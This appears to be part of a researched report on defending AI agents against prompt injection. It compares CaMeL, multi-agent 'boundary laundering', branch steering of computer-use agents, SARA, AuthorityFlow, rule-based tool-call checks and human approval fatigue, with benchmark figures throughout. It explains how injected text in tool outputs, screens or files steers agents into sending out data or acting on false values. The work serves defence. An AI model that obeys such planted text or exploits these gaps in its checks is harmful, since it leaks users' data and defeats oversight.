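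CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on 112 professional tasks that an agent completes by delegating to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers switched off CaMeL's policies, so these figures measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance.

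Switching off CaMeL's policies also removes much of its protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that without policies, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against CaMeL running the model MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but task completion collapsed. A buyer should therefore not combine a utility figure measured without policies with a security figure measured with them.

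### Agents that delegate to other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Suppose the courier company's agent asks a second agent, which handles email, to send out a summary of the handover note, and both run CaMeL. The first agent's planner never sees the note, but the interpreter inserts the summary into the request to the second agent. The second agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user, including text that the note's author may have controlled, and may add a step to its plan because of that text.

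Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They demonstrated it with three agents, each running CaMeL, that together sent job applicants' details to an outsider. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of such agents is vulnerable to it for some requests if even one tool returns untrusted data.

Multi-CaMeL, the proposed fix, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter keeps out anything that comes from a tool's output. The other carries values that the second agent can use but its planner can't read.

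The paper tests the repair, multi-CaMeL, on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got through separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so the test couldn't measure any benefit for that model. The paper warns that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work on it.

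### Fixed plans for computer use

An agent that operates a computer normally looks at the screen before each click, which seems incompatible with fixing the plan in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes branches for what the screen might show. While the plan runs, a separate vision model describes the screen and locates buttons, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with 5 calls and 52 lines for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

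The paper reports that this design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. With the defence, the agent solved 62 of them (57%) at least once in five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on a single attempt. A user who couldn't tell which of the five attempts had worked would get a result closer to the lower figure.

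False information on the screen can't add a step to the plan, but it can change which branch the interpreter takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, the vision model might mistake an advertisement for a dialog box that the plan says to close, and the agent would click on it. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here, because "click at this position" could mean anything. They tried two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, but some attacks got past each one.

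### Least privilege and separation

Much simpler measures can also limit the damage. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which developers can apply it. For the delivery agent, they might look like this:

| Level | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | No payroll or refund tools |
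| Individual calls | It can change an address only while handling a change request |
| Values in a call | Only orders on today's route |
| Data a tool returns | The address and delivery note, but no payment details |
| Work passed to another agent | A mapping agent gets the route, but no access to orders |

It is often hard to know in advance how much access a task needs. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* tests a filter that restricts the agent's tools. On AgentDojo, the filter lowered the attack success rate from 15.8% to 2.0% with GPT-4o-mini and from 33.3% to 1.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But it also lowered task completion, slightly with GPT-4o-mini (from 72% to 67%) and much more with Gemini (from 88% to 39%). Least privilege also can't remove a tool that the task requires, so an agent that has to send emails can still send one to the wrong person.

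Another measure is to separate private data from outside communication. An attacker can steal data through an injected instruction only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send something out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The courier company could use one agent to read customers' emails without access to other customers' records, and another to work with the records without an internet connection. Microsoft took a similar approach when it fixed EchoLeak.

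Separation does not stop a deceived agent from wrongly changing an address, because the change sends no data out. It is also impractical for an assistant that must use private information to answer outside emails.

### Checking each tool call

Instead of fixing the plan, developers can let the agent read and plan freely but check every consequential tool call before it runs. SARA, the system proposed in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, first works out from the user's request which kinds of action the user has permitted, and on which objects or recipients. A separate model then examines each tool output and records any action it seems to call for. Once such an output has appeared, each call with real effects must pass three tests:

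- The call falls within what the user asked for.
- Anything it depends on comes from earlier steps that SARA authorised.
- Each value has support other than the outside text that suggested the action.

For the third test, repetition doesn't count as support. SARA won't accept a new address just because a customer's note suggests it and it later appears in a search result.

The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed, then the attack success rate. In AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, agents have to react more often to what they find during a task.

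| Benchmark and model | No defence | CaMeL | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 72.5%, 15.8% | 40.9%, 0.11% | 66.7%, 0.06% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7%, 33.3% | 71.7%, 0.28% | 81.2%, 0.62% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 65.0%, 16.1% | 25.3%, 0.12% | 56.0%, 0.17% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.0%, 30.9% | 49.4%, 0.21% | 67.1%, 0.63% |

SARA completed many more tasks than CaMeL with similarly few successful attacks, although the models processed about twice as much text as without a defence. But SARA's tests rely on a language model's judgement, which an attacker might also deceive, and the paper says that SARA gives no formal guarantee. The attacks used four standard wordings that weren't tailored to SARA, so CaMeL's advantage is likely to be larger against an attacker who studies the defence.

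#### Checking where values come from

AuthorityFlow, a defence by Wang, Ma and colleagues, targets false values in otherwise correct tool calls. Before the agent chooses a value, the software determines which sources may settle which facts. It then traces each value in a proposed call back to its source. On their benchmark, it lowered the attack success rate from 93% to 9% with Qwen3.6-27B and from 58% to 6% with GPT-4o. When not under attack, the agents completed 83% and 74% of the tasks respectively, about 8 percentage points less than without the defence. CaMeL let through fewer attacks in the same tests but reduced task completion much more.

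Blocking a bad value doesn't give the agent the correct value it needs to finish the task. With AuthorityFlow, the agent running Qwen3.6-27B completed only 27% of its users' tasks under attack. Adding a step that proposed a replacement value and checked that too raised this to 58%.

#### LivePI's two layers

Zhao and colleagues also tested a two-layer defence on the live machine they built for LivePI. The first layer searches incoming text for phrases typical of injected instructions. The second applies fixed rules to every proposed tool call and either allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The outcome depends on the tool, its arguments and what the first layer found. The defence includes general rules and seven rules that the researchers wrote for the sensitive resources in their test, such as the cryptocurrency wallet.

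With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero across the 169 cases. The agent made 899 tool calls on 123 ordinary tasks. The defence held eight of those calls for review and blocked one.

These are good results for such simple rules, but Zhao and colleagues wrote the rules for the attacks in their own benchmark and tested them with only one model. Many tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside the seven special rules, so a company with more sensitive resources should expect more interruptions. The zero also counts harmful calls held for review as stopped, which is correct only if the reviewer would have refused them.

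### Asking a person

That assumption is doubtful if people review many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of its coding agent stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

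Anthropic's test with dangerous commands gives stronger evidence. According to the website Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to justify its own product decision. The classifier also missed one dangerous command in nine, which makes it a poor last line of defence. But the test gives little reason to rely on a person who has already reviewed dozens of requests.

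People may pay more attention to a plan than to single steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, though many of these may be poor rather than unsafe. With a CaMeL-style agent, the user can inspect the whole plan before it runs. For the few actions that need separate approval, the request should show the actual data and its source. The dispatcher is more likely to spot the false address if the software displays it and labels it as coming from an editable note.

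The CaMeL paper acknowledges that prompt injection is not yet solved. Somebody has to write and maintain the security policies, and users tire of too many approval requests. Willison hopes for a version with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface, but he is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

The courier company's policies can also be too loose and let harmful calls through, or so strict that employees will look for ways around them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends that tests also measure wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users.

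### False values in a permitted plan

A policy can control where data goes without establishing whether it is true. Suppose the company asks its agent to order the cheapest suitable tyres for a van. The plan is to compare prices from several shops and order from the cheapest. A false price on one page can determine which shop gets the order, even though the agent follows the plan. A spending limit would cap the loss but wouldn't reveal that the price was false.

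A false diagnosis is even harder to stop. If an agent reads a patient's records and tells a doctor the wrong illness, it may not make any tool call that a policy could refuse. CaMeL isn't designed to prevent such cases. For example, it doesn't aim to stop outside text from distorting a summary, as long as no private data leaks. This limit is reasonable, since a record of where a value came from can't show whether the value is correct. Checking that still requires comparing sources.

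Users can also give outside text control of an agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools the agent used. CaMeL's threat model likewise excludes a case in which a document tells the agent what to pay. The user has asked the agent to follow the document, so the software has no narrower request to enforce.

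### Limits for vehicles

The same approach works for a vehicle if a separate, simple controller enforces limits that don't depend on what the cameras and LiDAR report. A speed limit is the plainest example. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a,

stopping distance = v·t + v² / (2a)

With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 3 m/s², the delivery cart needs about 1 metre to stop from 5 km/h and about 8 metres from 20 km/h. A lower speed gives the cart more time to detect an obstacle that an attack hides at first. If the cart never detects the obstacle, the two still collide, but the cart has only a sixteenth as much kinetic energy at 5 km/h as at 20 km/h.

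The second limit is a safe stop. When its sensors disagree or a check fails, the cart slows down and stops somewhere out of the way. Engineers call this stopped state a minimal risk condition. But a cart that stops in the middle of a junction creates a new danger, and to pull over it has to rely on some of the sensors now in doubt. An attacker may also trigger the stop, as in the test with the false wall.

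The cart can then ask a human for help. In a car with a driver, this can't be the first response to an emergency. A driver who hasn't been watching the road may need five seconds to take over, and at 60 km/h the car travels about 83 metres in that time, so it has to keep itself safe until the driver is ready. A remote operator has more time once the cart has stopped, but may be looking at the same manipulated camera image, so the operator's screen should also show the LiDAR data and the map. An operator who has cleared dozens of harmless stops may also start to clear them by habit, like the users of coding agents.

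Least privilege also applies to physical actions. The company could fit the cart's compartment with a lock that opens only with a code sent to the customer's phone. A false address might then send the cart to the wrong door, but the person there couldn't take out the medicine.
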